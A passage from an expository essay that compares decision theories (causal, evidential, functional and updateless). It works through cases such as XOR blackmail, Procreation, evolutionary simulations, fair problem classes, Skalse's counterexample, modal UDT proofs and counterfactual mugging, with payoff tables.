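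The case comes from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015). The victim is an artificial agent that trades shares. It assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, so its expected loss before any message arrives is $600,000. Once the message arrives, EDT recommends meeting any demand below $150 million.

In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, EDT's result depends on what the agent expects herself to do. She can take $1 or $100, but there is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 medical check. If she is nearly certain that she will take the $1, she regards taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her, so EDT recommends the $1. If she starts out nearly certain that she will take the $100, the same reasoning recommends the $100. Scoring EDT on this problem therefore requires specifying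 her initial expectations. XOR blackmail doesn't have this complication, except in the extreme case where the agent gives paying zero probability.

### Where FDT and UDT do worse

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory dominates all others over all problems. For example, a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, or to everyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares call such problems unfair and claim that FDT does best in fair ones. Their critics have looked for less artificial cases in which FDT loses.

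Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a problem called Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. The man would rather live miserably than not exist.

Suppose that a happy childless life is worth 10 to him, a miserable life with children 4, and never existing 0. He is 80% confident that his father followed FDT, and if his father didn't, he would have been born whatever FDT recommended. Under FDT, he compares what would follow if FDT recommended having children with what would follow if it didn't. If it did, he would exist and be miserable, which is worth 4. If it didn't, there is an 80% chance that he would never have been born, so the expected value is 0.2 × 10 = 2. FDT therefore recommends having children. CDT takes his existence for granted,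 so it recommends staying childless, which is worth 10.

One commenter objects that such a family could never begin. The father would have had children only because of his own father, and so on back to someone who had no such reason and stayed childless. Schwarz replies that the man has only some reason to think his father was in the same position. This seems to answer the objection, because if one in five followers of FDT has a father who followed another theory and wanted children, the man's 80% confidence is accurate and the family has a beginning.

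The harder question, which also arises in the twin prisoner's dilemma, is whose theory to vary. In Procreation, if we change only the son's theory, he gets 10 with CDT and 4 with FDT. If we change the father's theory as well, the son gets 4 when both use FDT and is never born when both use CDT. A defender of FDT can use the second comparison to deny that FDT does worse than CDT in Procreation.

That defence is not available in a case that another commenter proposed and Schwarz worked out in his replies. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday, she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that she paid $20 because she had worked out that FDT would tell him to return the $9, which amused her, and that she would otherwise have paid him $10. By FDT's reasoning, Fred ends up with $11 if he returns the money and $10 if he doesn't, so FDT recommends returning it. But Alice didn't check which theory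 Fred follows, so if he follows CDT or EDT, he still receives $20 and keeps all of it.

UDT gives the same advice as FDT in both cases if the father's decision, or Alice's calculation, counts as another run of the agent's own algorithm. Scoring by average winnings, and changing only the agent's own theory, the results so far are:

| Pair | A problem the first theory wins | A problem the second theory wins |
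|---|---|---|
| EDT and CDT | Newcomb's problem | XOR blackmail |
| FDT and CDT | Newcomb's problem | Alice's $20 |
| FDT and EDT | XOR blackmail | Alice's $20 |

Over a class that contains all three problems, none of these theories dominates another.

### How much each problem counts

A complete ranking needs a way to combine wins and losses. The obvious one is a weighted average:

Score(T) = Σ w(i) × S(T, i)

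Here S(T, i) is the average result of theory T's followers in problem i, and w(i) is the share of cases in which that problem comes up. If one theory dominates another, it has the higher score for any positive weights. So the weights affect which theory ranks higher only when neither theory dominates the other.

Take a class of two problems, Newcomb's and the coins-and-signals game. In thousands of dollars, EDT scores 990 in Newcomb's problem and CDT 11. In Weatherson's game, EDT scores 42 and Gallow's version of CDT 127. To combine these figures, we have to treat one unit of utility in that game as worth $1,000. Let f be the share of cases that are Newcomb problems. EDT then has the higher score if

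990f + 42(1 − f) > 11f + 127(1 − f)

This simplifies to 979f > 85(1 − f), so f must be greater than 85 ÷ 1,064, or about 8%.

Now shrink the prizes in Newcomb's problem. Both theories give the same advice as before, since their advice depends only on the ratio between the prizes, but the threshold changes a great deal:

| Prizes in Newcomb's problem | EDT's lead there, in thousands | Share of Newcomb problems EDT needs |
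|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 and $1,000 | 979 | 8% |
| $100,000 and $100 | 97.9 | 46% |
| $10,000 and $10 | 9.79 | 90% |

The ranking therefore depends on how often each problem arises and how much is at stake in it, measured on a common scale. Neither CDT nor EDT supplies these figures, and Sjölander's metric doesn't either, because it ranks theories within one problem at a time.

One way to get the frequencies is to count only problems that people might actually face. Neal argues that a theory should work for real problems without fantastic elements, and should agree with the intuitions people still have after thinking about related cases. He concludes that CDT gives the right advice in all the realistic problems he examines, but he bases this on intuitions about causes rather than on average winnings. Even with his realistic predictor, who sorts people into categories, one-boxers end up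 richer on average, so someone could accept his selection of problems and still rank EDT first.

The frequencies may also depend on the theory an agent follows. Followers of FDT refuse to pay blackmailers, so blackmailers who can recognise them will mostly leave them alone. An engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime should take this into account. Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. He thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better on that measure than selfish followers of FDT, though he admits he can't prove his measure is the right one.

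How well agents do also depends on what they care about. Schwarz says that if he had to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a follower of CDT who cares about other people. Suppose two prisoners each get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. If each cares about the other's sentence as much as her own, staying silent is never worse than confessing and sometimes better. Followers of CDT with those preferences can therefore cooperate without adopting FDT.

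Another commenter on Schwarz's post tries to avoid weights by treating thought experiments like the pass-or-fail tests that programmers run on software. A theory passes if its strategy gets the highest possible score, and the best theory is the one that passes every test. Schwarz replies that somebody still has to decide what counts as passing. And if no theory passes every test, counting passes gives a problem worth $10 the same weight as one worth $1,000,000.

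### Average, worst case and greatest regret

There are ways to break the deadlock without knowing how often each problem comes up. One is to give all the problems equal weight. Another is to compare the theories' worst scores. A third uses regret, which is how far a theory falls short of the best available score in a problem, and prefers the theory whose greatest regret is smallest. Here are the results for the same two problems, again in thousands of dollars:

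| | Equal-weight average | Worst score | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, usual Newcomb prizes | 516 | 42 | 85 |
| Gallow's CDT, usual Newcomb prizes | 69 | 11 | 979 |
| EDT, prizes divided by 100 | 26.0 | 9.9 | 85 |
| Gallow's CDT, prizes divided by 100 | 63.6 | 0.1 | 9.8 |

With the usual prizes, all three methods favour EDT. With the smaller prizes, the average and the greatest regret favour CDT, while the worst score still favours EDT.

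Ranking theories by their worst score also lets irrelevant payments change the order. Suppose that everybody who faces the Newcomb problem with the smaller prizes also receives $100,000, whatever she chooses. EDT's worst score is now the 42 from the other game, and CDT's is 100.1, so CDT moves ahead. The payment changes neither theory's advice nor anybody's regret. But regret depends on which theories are being compared, so adding a third theory can reverse the order of the other two.

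Statisticians face the same choice when they compare rules for estimating an unknown quantity. They call a rule admissible if no other rule does at least as well whatever the truth is and better in at least one case. This standard is weak enough that a rule that ignores all the data and always estimates 37 usually meets it, because no other rule can match it when the answer is exactly 37. Similarly, no decision theory dominates the rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet when the comparison covers all problems, since some predictor might reward only the people who follow that rule.

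Abraham Wald, who founded this branch of statistics in the 1940s, also showed that when the number of possible truths is finite, every admissible rule is best on average under some weighting of those truths. So a statistician who has discarded the inadmissible rules still has to choose weights, or instead adopt a principle such as choosing the rule with the best worst case.

The "no free lunch" theorems in computer science suggest that giving every conceivable problem the same weight doesn't help rank the theories. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all methods of searching for the best value of an unknown function do equally well on average over all possible functions, as long as they never check the same place twice. For example, suppose there are two drawers, each of which either holds a coin or is empty. Someone who opens the left drawer first finds a coin immediately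 in two of the four possible arrangements, and so does someone who opens the right drawer first.

For any problem in which followers of EDT do better than followers of CDT, one can describe another in which a mind reader swaps their payments. If the two problems have equal weight, the theories tie on average across them. One theory may still do better on average in the actual world, where some problems are far more common than others. But anyone who ranks the theories by their averages has to defend the weight given to each problem.

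### Simulated contests

A simulation seems to avoid arguments about weights, because the programs compete with each other. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, put programs following FDT or CDT into three games. In each generation, 1% of the population reproduced and 1% died, with high scorers more likely to reproduce and low scorers more likely to die. Another 0.1% changed type at random. Topper left out EDT, citing its problems and its unpopularity.

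The first game was a prisoner's dilemma among 10,000 programs. Each program scored 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 10 and the other scored 1. A third of the programs followed FDT, a third followed CDT and always defected, and a third always cooperated. Each program received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. The FDT programs cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT program. In the first generation, their expected average score was 6.8, compared with 6.1 for the CDT programs and 3.1 for the unconditional cooperators.

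FDT then took over the population, even when CDT started with a large majority, although without mutations the ratio stayed at about nine to one in CDT's favour. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT programs always defected and did no better than CDT. They began to outperform CDT when the signal was right around 65% of the time.

Topper concludes that FDT dominates CDT in this setting. But the rules excluded a program that would have beaten both, one that always defects but gives off FDT's signal. In the first generation it would average 4 against defectors, 10 against cooperators and 9.4 against FDT programs, or 7.8 overall. FDT wins because programs can recognise its followers and no other program can imitate them. Followers of EDT who could recognise each other would probably have done as well as FDT, since EDT also recommends cooperating with a twin.

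In the second game, 3,000 programs faced the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who was right 99% of the time. FDT took over within 100 generations. This was predictable from the payoffs, because a follower of FDT averages 9,910 per round and a follower of CDT averages 1,100. When Topper chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly took over in three of six runs. The scores counted every round, including those in which the large box was empty. If Topper had compared only programs that could see the large prize, CDT would have won every time.

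In the third game, each program guessed two-thirds of the average of everybody's guesses, from 0 to 100. With equal numbers of FDT, CDT and random programs, the FDT programs guessed 21.05, which was exactly right, and the CDT programs guessed 23.68. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. But Topper had programmed followers of CDT to leave each other out when predicting the average. CDT doesn't require this, and Topper acknowledges that it is rather shallow. A follower of CDT who correctly predicted everyone else's guesses would also have guessed 21.05, so the FDT programs' advantage came from information that the CDT programs lacked.

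More recent experiments compare learning programs. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that doesn't assign probabilities to some of the possibilities it considers. It works out each policy's lowest expected value across those possibilities, and chooses the policy for which that value is highest.

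Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. The agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which gave it the highest average payoff. They say that it outperforms classical decision theories, but they didn't test any agents that follow CDT or EDT. They acknowledge that EDT would have made the same choices, though they think it would have done so for the wrong reason. The agent also had nothing to learn, because they gave it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way its policy affected the prediction. By telling it how its policy affected the prediction, they assumed an answer to the question that divides CDT from its rivals.

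Their other main experiment is more informative about how to break ties. An agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which pays 1 with a probability of 0.7 and the other with a probability of 0.3. In a risky world, the better lever also occasionally costs 1,000, while in a safe world it never does. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world, while ordinary Bayesian agents do. The table gives each agent's median regret. Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for an agent that knows which world it is in.

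| | 99% of worlds risky | 1% of worlds risky |
|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian agent | 9.6 | 39.6 |
| Bayesian who thinks 1% are risky | 609.6 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent's greatest regret is smaller, but neither agent dominates. If we treat the medians as averages and mix the two settings, the infra-Bayesian agent has lower average regret as long as the mostly risky setting makes up more than about 6% of cases. In that setting, a Bayesian who correctly thought that 99% of worlds were risky also had a median regret of 9.6. The title's claim about worst-case robustness is fair, but the experiment compares ways of handling uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether an agent should follow CDT, EDT or UDT.

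### Switching to whichever theory wins

If each theory does better in some problems, a person might use each one where it does better. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that someone could in principle outperform both CDT and EDT by switching between them. In the class of two problems above, a person who switched would score 990 by following EDT in Newcomb's problem and 127 by following Gallow's theory in the coins-and-signals game. She would therefore dominate both EDT and Gallow's theory.

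To switch between theories, she has to know which one does better in each problem, and that depends on how they are scored. Chloe would say that CDT does better in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxers get more than they would by one-boxing, given what is already in the boxes. The switcher would have to reject Chloe's way of scoring before deciding when to switch.

She also needs a reason to follow the switching rule when the time comes. If the coin has landed tails, the rule requires her to say "Up" when the payoff x is 400 and "Down" when it is 50. But she can no longer receive x, so neither EDT nor Gallow's theory gives her a reason to consider it. By following the rule, she would in effect be carrying out the plan that had the best average at the start, which is what UDT recommends. A follower of UDT also scores 990 and 127, without consulting either of the other theories.

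Switching does not dominate over all problems either. A mind reader could pay $1,000,000 to everyone who sticks to a single theory, and followers of CDT and EDT would collect the money while the switcher got nothing. She could call that problem rigged, as Yudkowsky and Soares call one in which a mind reader rewards followers of EDT, but she would then have to say which problems count and why.

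## Fair problems, and whether two theories face the same problem

A mind reader could pick any decision theory and fine each of its followers $1,000,000, whatever they chose. They would end up poorer than everyone else, but the fine would not be evidence that the theory gives bad advice.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose comparing decision theories only on fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. In *Fair problem class*, Yudkowsky (2017) mentions policies as well as choices, so payoffs may also depend on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose. A problem that pays her $10 for choosing X is fair, but one that pays her only if she chose X because it comes first in the alphabet is unfair, since someone who chose X for the money would get nothing.

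### Which predictors are fair

If a problem is fair under this definition, two people who would make the same choice for different reasons have the same chances of the same payoffs.

Newcomb's problem passes this test. If a follower of EDT and a follower of FDT would both take one box, each has a 99% chance of finding it full. The problem would be unfair if the predictor scanned people's brains and left the box empty for anyone who followed CDT. A follower of CDT who took one box by mistake would then get nothing, while a follower of EDT who took one box would get $1,000,000. But a predictor can fairly read people's theories if she uses them only to predict their choices.

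*An introduction to Newcomblike problems* contrasts Newcomb's problem with a game that the player cannot win, whatever she does. In Newcomb's problem, she can win by taking one box. Yudkowsky and Soares write that she has to take one box *predictably*, and a two-boxer can point out that the prediction has already been made when she chooses.

The definition is harder to apply when the predictor looks at neither choices nor theories. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) imagines a predictor who relies on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. A Scot and an Englishwoman who would make the same choice can then expect different payoffs. If fairness requires outcomes to depend only on behaviour, this problem is unfair. But the smoking lesion is then unfair too, because its outcome depends on the state of an artery, and Yudkowsky and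 Soares count it among FDT's successes.

They could allow payoffs to depend on other facts about the agent, provided those facts have nothing to do with her decision theory. The Scottish problem would then be fair. But MacAskill points out that FDT would most naturally recommend taking both boxes, because the predictor isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm. He objects that the intuition for taking one box never depended on how the predictor makes its prediction.

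### The claim that FDT does best

Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT appears superior to CDT and EDT in all fair problems, and that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. They rely on a series of examples, three of which need explanation.

In one version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

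In mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once it is running, the victim can stop it only by paying $1,000. The blackmailer is a perfect predictor, and starts the program only if the victim would pay. She therefore targets followers of CDT and EDT, who would pay, but not followers of FDT, who would refuse. Even if she sometimes targets refusers by mistake, refusing is better on average as long as this happens to fewer than one in a thousand of them. But a refuser who is targeted by mistake loses $1,000,000, when paying would have cost her $1,000.

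The last example is a version of the meeting with Death from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares. In this version, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1, and Death can predict even the toss of a mental coin. On Joyce's version of CDT, the man ends up thinking he is about equally likely to stay or flee. If he lets a coin with those odds decide, he dies either way, and about half the time he has also paid the $1. Followers of EDT and FDT stay in Damascus and save the money.

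The table shows how far each theory's followers fall short of the best result among the three. It assumes that both twins follow the same theory, that the smoking lesion does not influence which theory people follow, and that the mechanical blackmailer never makes a mistake. In XOR blackmail, as before, one house in a hundred has termites.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, predictor right 99% of the time | $979,000 | $0 | $0 |
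| Twin prisoner's dilemma | $999,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Death in Damascus | about $0.50 | $0 | $0 |
| Smoking lesion, with smoking worth $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| XOR blackmail | $0 | $990 | $0 |
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

FDT's results are impressive, but Yudkowsky and Soares chose the problems. They acknowledge that they have neither a formal criterion for telling fair problems from unfair ones nor a general metric for comparing theories. They also write that they don't yet know whether FDT is optimal, or even how to define optimality formally.

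The result for the twins also depends on which theories the other players follow. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* mentions a one-shot prisoner's dilemma tournament with one follower of CDT and 99 followers of "logical" decision theories, the family that includes FDT and UDT. Suppose the players can't tell each other apart and the payoffs are the same as the twins'. The 99 cooperate, because nearly all their opponents reason as they do, and average about $989,900 a game. The follower of CDT defects and gets $1,001,000 every time. A defender of FDT can reply that in a tournament of 100 followers of CDT, everybody would get $1,000.

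*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives a more general argument for one part of UDT. An agent who chooses a whole policy could always choose to respond to each observation as a follower of CDT would, so she should never do worse than that follower. But the same paper describes a game in which a program that follows UDT does badly against a human whose choice it can predict. Each player writes down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human writes 9, confident that the program will predict this and settle for 1. A much simpler program that always writes 5 would have earned $5 if the human had known how it worked. The payoffs depend only on what a program writes and how it would respond, so the game seems fair.

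### A fair problem for every theory to lose

In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) argues that every decision theory X loses to some rival in a problem that seems fair. An agent may take one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $2,000 if X forbids taking it, and nothing if X permits it. The agent knows all this.

| What X permits | Opaque box holds | Followers of X get | Best available |
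|---|---|---|---|
| only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

If X permits only one of the boxes, people who follow a theory that recommends the other get $1,000 more than X's followers. If X permits either, its followers never get more than people who always take the transparent box, and they get less whenever they take the opaque one.

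Whoever fills the boxes has to work out what X recommends, but doesn't need to know who will choose or which theory that person follows. Everybody therefore faces the same boxes with the same contents. Two people who take the same box always get the same amount, and followers of X can't complain, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem, that other people had better options.

Schwarz's story about Alice and Fred is similar, because Alice relied on what FDT would recommend, not on which theory Fred followed. By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, this looks like a fair problem, and FDT does worse on it than CDT.

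Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar difficulty in a footnote. In their example, Fiona follows FDT and Carl follows CDT. Suppose somebody punishes anyone who acts as a copy of Fiona would. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl might win it. They consider the game unfair to Fiona, and suggest comparing her result with Carl's in a game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of *Carl* would. But they don't know a principled way to find the matching problem.

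In Skalse's example, the matching problem is easy to find, and it favours FDT. In the problem built for FDT, the opaque box would be empty if FDT permitted taking it, so FDT recommends the transparent box and its followers get $1,000. No theory's followers can get more than that in the problem built for their own theory. A follower of CDT facing the problem built for CDT has the same difficulty as in Death in Damascus, because whichever box she expects CDT to recommend, the other one looks better. But Fiona and Carl are now choosing between different pairs of boxes, so a defender of CDT may ask why their results should be compared.

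The pseudonymous writer drnickbone raised the same issue earlier in *Problematic Problems for TDT*. (TDT, or timeless decision theory, is Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT.) Omega sets up Newcomb's problem, but fills the opaque box if a simulated follower of TDT took one box when facing this same problem. Real followers of TDT reason as the simulation did, so they take one box and get $1,000,000. Everybody else can work out that the box is full and take both, for $1,001,000. drnickbone asks in what sense Newcomb's problem is fair if this one is unfair.

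One possible answer is that the players have different information. A follower of CDT knows that she isn't the simulation, while a follower of TDT can't be sure. Skalse considers a reply of this kind and distinguishes three ways in which two agents' situations can be equivalent:

- Physically: they have the same possible states and acts, and the acts have the same consequences and utilities.
- Experientially: the agents observe the same things before they decide.
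- Epistemically: the agents give the same probability to every proposition.

In Skalse's problem, a follower of X and a follower of a rival theory are in physically and experientially equivalent situations. But if each knows her own theory, they assign different probabilities to the opaque box's contents given each choice, so their situations are not epistemically equivalent. If facing the same problem requires epistemic equivalence, the counterexample fails.

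This way out creates a problem for FDT's defenders. A follower of EDT and a follower of CDT who know their own theories can predict their own choices in Newcomb's problem, and so infer what is probably in the opaque box. They assign different probabilities to its contents, so by the same standard they also face different problems, and the one-boxer's million no longer shows that her theory did better. The comparison would be valid only between agents who can't predict what they will do.

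Skalse also considers the reply that X recommends the right choice even though its followers do worse. If X recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and if it permitted the opaque one, they could end up with nothing. But a follower of the rival theory takes the opaque box and gets $2,000, and it would be odd to call her choice wrong. So the rational choice would have to depend on which theory the agent already follows. Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

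### Proofs about modal UDT

Mathematical results exist for a simplified theory called modal UDT. It uses provability logic, a formal language for reasoning about what a set of axioms can prove, in this case the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard ones for whole numbers. A problem can refer directly to what the agent does. If the agent also ran the problem, neither computation could finish without the other's result, so the agent searches for proofs about the problem instead.

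*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes the basic procedure, in which the agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best, it looks for a proof that one of its policies leads to that outcome. It adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof, and uses a default if it finds none. No real computer could carry out the whole search, so the procedure is meant as a definition of the best choice, not a practical program.

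The formal counterpart of a fair problem is a "provably extensional" problem, one for which the logic can prove that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. Newcomb's problem qualifies if the predictor runs the agent's program and never makes a mistake, since one-boxers then always get $1,000,000 and two-boxers always get $1,000.

Even in this limited class, no modal decision theory is best in every problem. For any such theory, one can construct a provably extensional problem that computes what the theory would choose in it. An agent gets the second-best outcome for making that choice and the best outcome for making any other. Skalse's example with the boxes uses the same construction without the formal logic.

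Modal UDT can get the best available outcome in any given provably extensional problem if one adds suitable true axioms to Peano arithmetic. These axioms can list what each action leads to. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version. In any provably extensional problem, UDT does at least as well as any rival modal theory if UDT's axioms are strong enough to prove what the rival does in that problem and what outcome it gets.

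To outline the proof, suppose that the rival takes action a and gets outcome j. Because the problem is provably extensional, UDT can prove that it would also get j by taking a. UDT searches from the best outcome downwards, so it either finds this proof and does equally well or has already stopped at an outcome at least as good. According to a comment on the post, the extra axioms need not be specific to the problem, because a sufficiently strong axiom about the consistency of arithmetic is enough.

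These results don't contradict the negative one, because the axioms may depend on the problem. The theorem shows that when modal UDT loses to another modal theory in a problem of this class, stronger axioms would have prevented the loss. But for any fixed axioms, one can build another problem that defeats that version of UDT, so the theorem doesn't identify one agent that does best in all fair problems. The result counts in UDT's favour, but as in Sjölander's theorem about personal decision theory, the winner has knowledge that its rivals may lack.

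The theorem also doesn't extend to predictors who reason about an agent instead of running its program. Consider two problems:

- The agent gets a good outcome only if Peano arithmetic proves that it takes action a.
- The agent gets a good outcome only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does not take action a.

An agent that always takes action a succeeds in one of these problems, and an agent that never takes it succeeds in the other. No modal theory succeeds in both. To do so, a theory would have to act differently in the two problems, and Peano arithmetic would have to prove that it does.

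But a modal theory bases its choice only on what is provable. If arithmetic were inconsistent, everything would be provable, and the theory would act the same way in both problems. So a proof that it acts differently would yield a proof that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out, unless arithmetic is inconsistent.

These two problems are not extensional, since two agents may take the same action when only one of them provably does so. But they aren't obviously unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares defend Newcomb's problem by saying that the predictor doesn't care why people take one box as long as they do so predictably. The predictors here also reward people for acting predictably, and they make their predictions by proof. A defender of UDT who excludes these problems will need a reason that doesn't also exclude ordinary versions of Newcomb's problem, in which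 the predictor studies people without running an exact copy of them.

### Why fair problems should matter

MacAskill thinks that doing best in fair problems is a weak argument for FDT when its defenders can neither define that class of problems nor explain why it is interesting. He adds that even with a definition, the argument would beg the question. Defenders of CDT think that taking both boxes has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, and by EDT's formula, abstaining has the higher expected utility in the smoking lesion. Calling these problems fair doesn't settle which way of calculating expected utility is right.

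The complaint that the class is uninteresting seems the easier one to answer. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends the idea of fair problems by appealing to symmetry. The argument is presumably that for every being that might fine followers of FDT, there might be another that fines followers of CDT, so an agent with no evidence about such beings can ignore them.

The same reasoning doesn't make Newcomb's problem irrelevant. In its mirror image, the predictor fills the opaque box for people she expects to take both boxes. Followers of all three theories would take both and usually get $1,001,000, so the mirror image doesn't cancel FDT's lead over CDT in the original. A good theory can adapt to rewards for particular choices but not to fines for following the theory itself. This is a good reason to care about fair problems, though the symmetry might not hold in the actual world. MacAskill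 remarks that if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his child to follow some other theory.

The charge of begging the question is harder to answer. Abram Demski, a researcher who commented on MacAskill's essay, replies that UDT meets a clear standard of success by getting the highest expected utility according to its own prior. Demski also thinks that a decision problem should come with a "construction", a definite procedure that predictably puts agents into the situation described, and that we should score agents on how well they handle the whole procedure, including outcomes that might have happened but didn't. Demski considers this straightforward with one player, but not with several, or when the agent is uncertain about mathematical facts.

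This gives "the most utility" a precise meaning in many problems, which MacAskill had found missing from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. But UDT just is the rule of choosing the policy that looks best from the prior, so it is bound to do well on a score that uses the prior. Someone who judges acts by the evidence the agent now has, as CDT and EDT both do, has no reason to accept that score. (The disagreement is starkest in Bomb, MacAskill's case in which FDT recommends an act that the agent knows will kill her.)

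### One agent or two

A more radical objection is that FDT is not directly comparable with CDT and EDT, because FDT in effect counts every copy of an algorithm as the same agent. A decision problem includes an agent, so if two theories differ on who the agent is, they address different problems.

The twin prisoner's dilemma is the main example. Lewis argued in 1979 that it has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares's version also uses the same dollar amounts. A follower of CDT expects $1,000 more from defecting, however likely her twin is to cooperate, so she defects. Followers of EDT and FDT compare $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection, so they cooperate.

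The twin need not be a perfect copy. If she makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time, cooperating is worth $900,000 by EDT's formula and defecting is worth $101,000. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* also recommends cooperating when the match is 90%.

According to the objection, followers of FDT do better here only because FDT treats the two prisoners as one agent. If one agent really controlled both bodies, CDT would also recommend cooperating.

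The objection that such a victory is worthless uses the example of "genetic decision theory", which counts everyone with the same genes as the same agent. When identical twins face the dilemma, the theory recommends cooperating because, according to the theory, both will do whatever "the agent" does. If both twins follow it, each gets $1,000,000 and the theory outperforms CDT, but nobody would conclude from this that identical twins are a single agent.

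The proposed remedy is to decide on other grounds what an agent is, and then compare only theories that share that view. FDT becomes updateless CDT if agents are physical individuals, and CDT becomes an updateful version of FDT if they are algorithms. In either case, the two theories then differ only on whether the agent should choose based on her prior or her present beliefs.

One reply is that we can check whether treating two bodies as one agent fits how they behave. Two computers running the same program on the same input give the same output, but identical twins often make different choices, so genetic decision theory relies on a false prediction. A follower of the theory whose twin followed CDT would cooperate while the twin defected, and would get nothing. On this view, the theory's success with cooperative twins was luck, and a fuller record of its results would show the error.

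This reply rules out genetic decision theory, but it doesn't decide between FDT and CDT. A follower of CDT can accept that her psychological twin will choose as she does. She denies only that this gives her a reason to cooperate, so observing what the twins choose would not prove her wrong.

The objection's claim that no meaningful comparison is possible also goes too far. We can describe the dilemma as two people in separate rooms who each press a button and receive money, without saying whether they are one agent or two. Everybody can then agree that a pair of FDT followers leaves with $2,000,000 and a pair of CDT followers with $2,000. The remaining dispute is over whether to compare whole pairs or to change only one prisoner's theory.

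A further difficulty for FDT is that two people cannot count as running the same algorithm just because they choose alike. The Scots in MacAskill's example also tend to choose alike, and so do people with the smoking lesion. FDT is supposed to treat those patterns as mere correlations, while treating the twin's choice as depending on the agent's own algorithm.

MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm something is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the minus sign means the same to its users as it does to us, the calculator computes the negative of each answer. If it means "positive" to them, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. Nothing inside the calculator determines which description is correct. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a full statement of FDT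 needs an account of when two algorithms are similar, and leaves that account to future work.

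## Outcomes judged before or after the evidence comes in

People who agree about which problems are fair and who counts as a single agent can still rank two theories differently if they average outcomes using probabilities from different times. An ex ante evaluation uses the probabilities an agent had before some piece of evidence arrived, and an ex post evaluation uses the probabilities she has afterwards.

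In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill gives an example in which the evaluator's knowledge reverses the ranking. He imagines that his daughter is about to face Newcomb's boxes, which were filled by a predictor who died long ago. If he didn't know what was in the opaque box, he would hope that she follows EDT or FDT. If he had looked inside, he would hope that she follows CDT, because she would then get $1,000 more whatever the box contained.

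### A coin that has already landed

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which the agent herself receives the evidence. Omega, the imaginary predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks her for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. After the coin has landed tails, Omega, who never lies, explains these rules to her and asks for the $100.

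| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuses if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Ex ante, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Ex post, paying costs $100 and brings her nothing. CDT and EDT therefore recommend refusing, and UDT recommends paying. Nesov rules out some easier reasons to pay. She will never meet Omega again, she had no chance to sign a contract before the toss, and she can't appeal to parallel worlds in which the coin landed heads, because it lands tails in practically all of them.

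Payers end up $4,950 richer than refusers on average across everyone Omega tosses a coin for, but $100 poorer among the people Omega asks for money. Sjölander's metric makes the first comparison, since it averages over a whole population. Nesov asks whether paying is "an example of winning", and according to LessWrong, the slogan "Rationalists Should Win" could equally be advice to refuse. Yudkowsky says that most people do favour paying if Omega makes such offers regularly. But that changes the case, since a payer almost always comes out ahead over many separate tosses.

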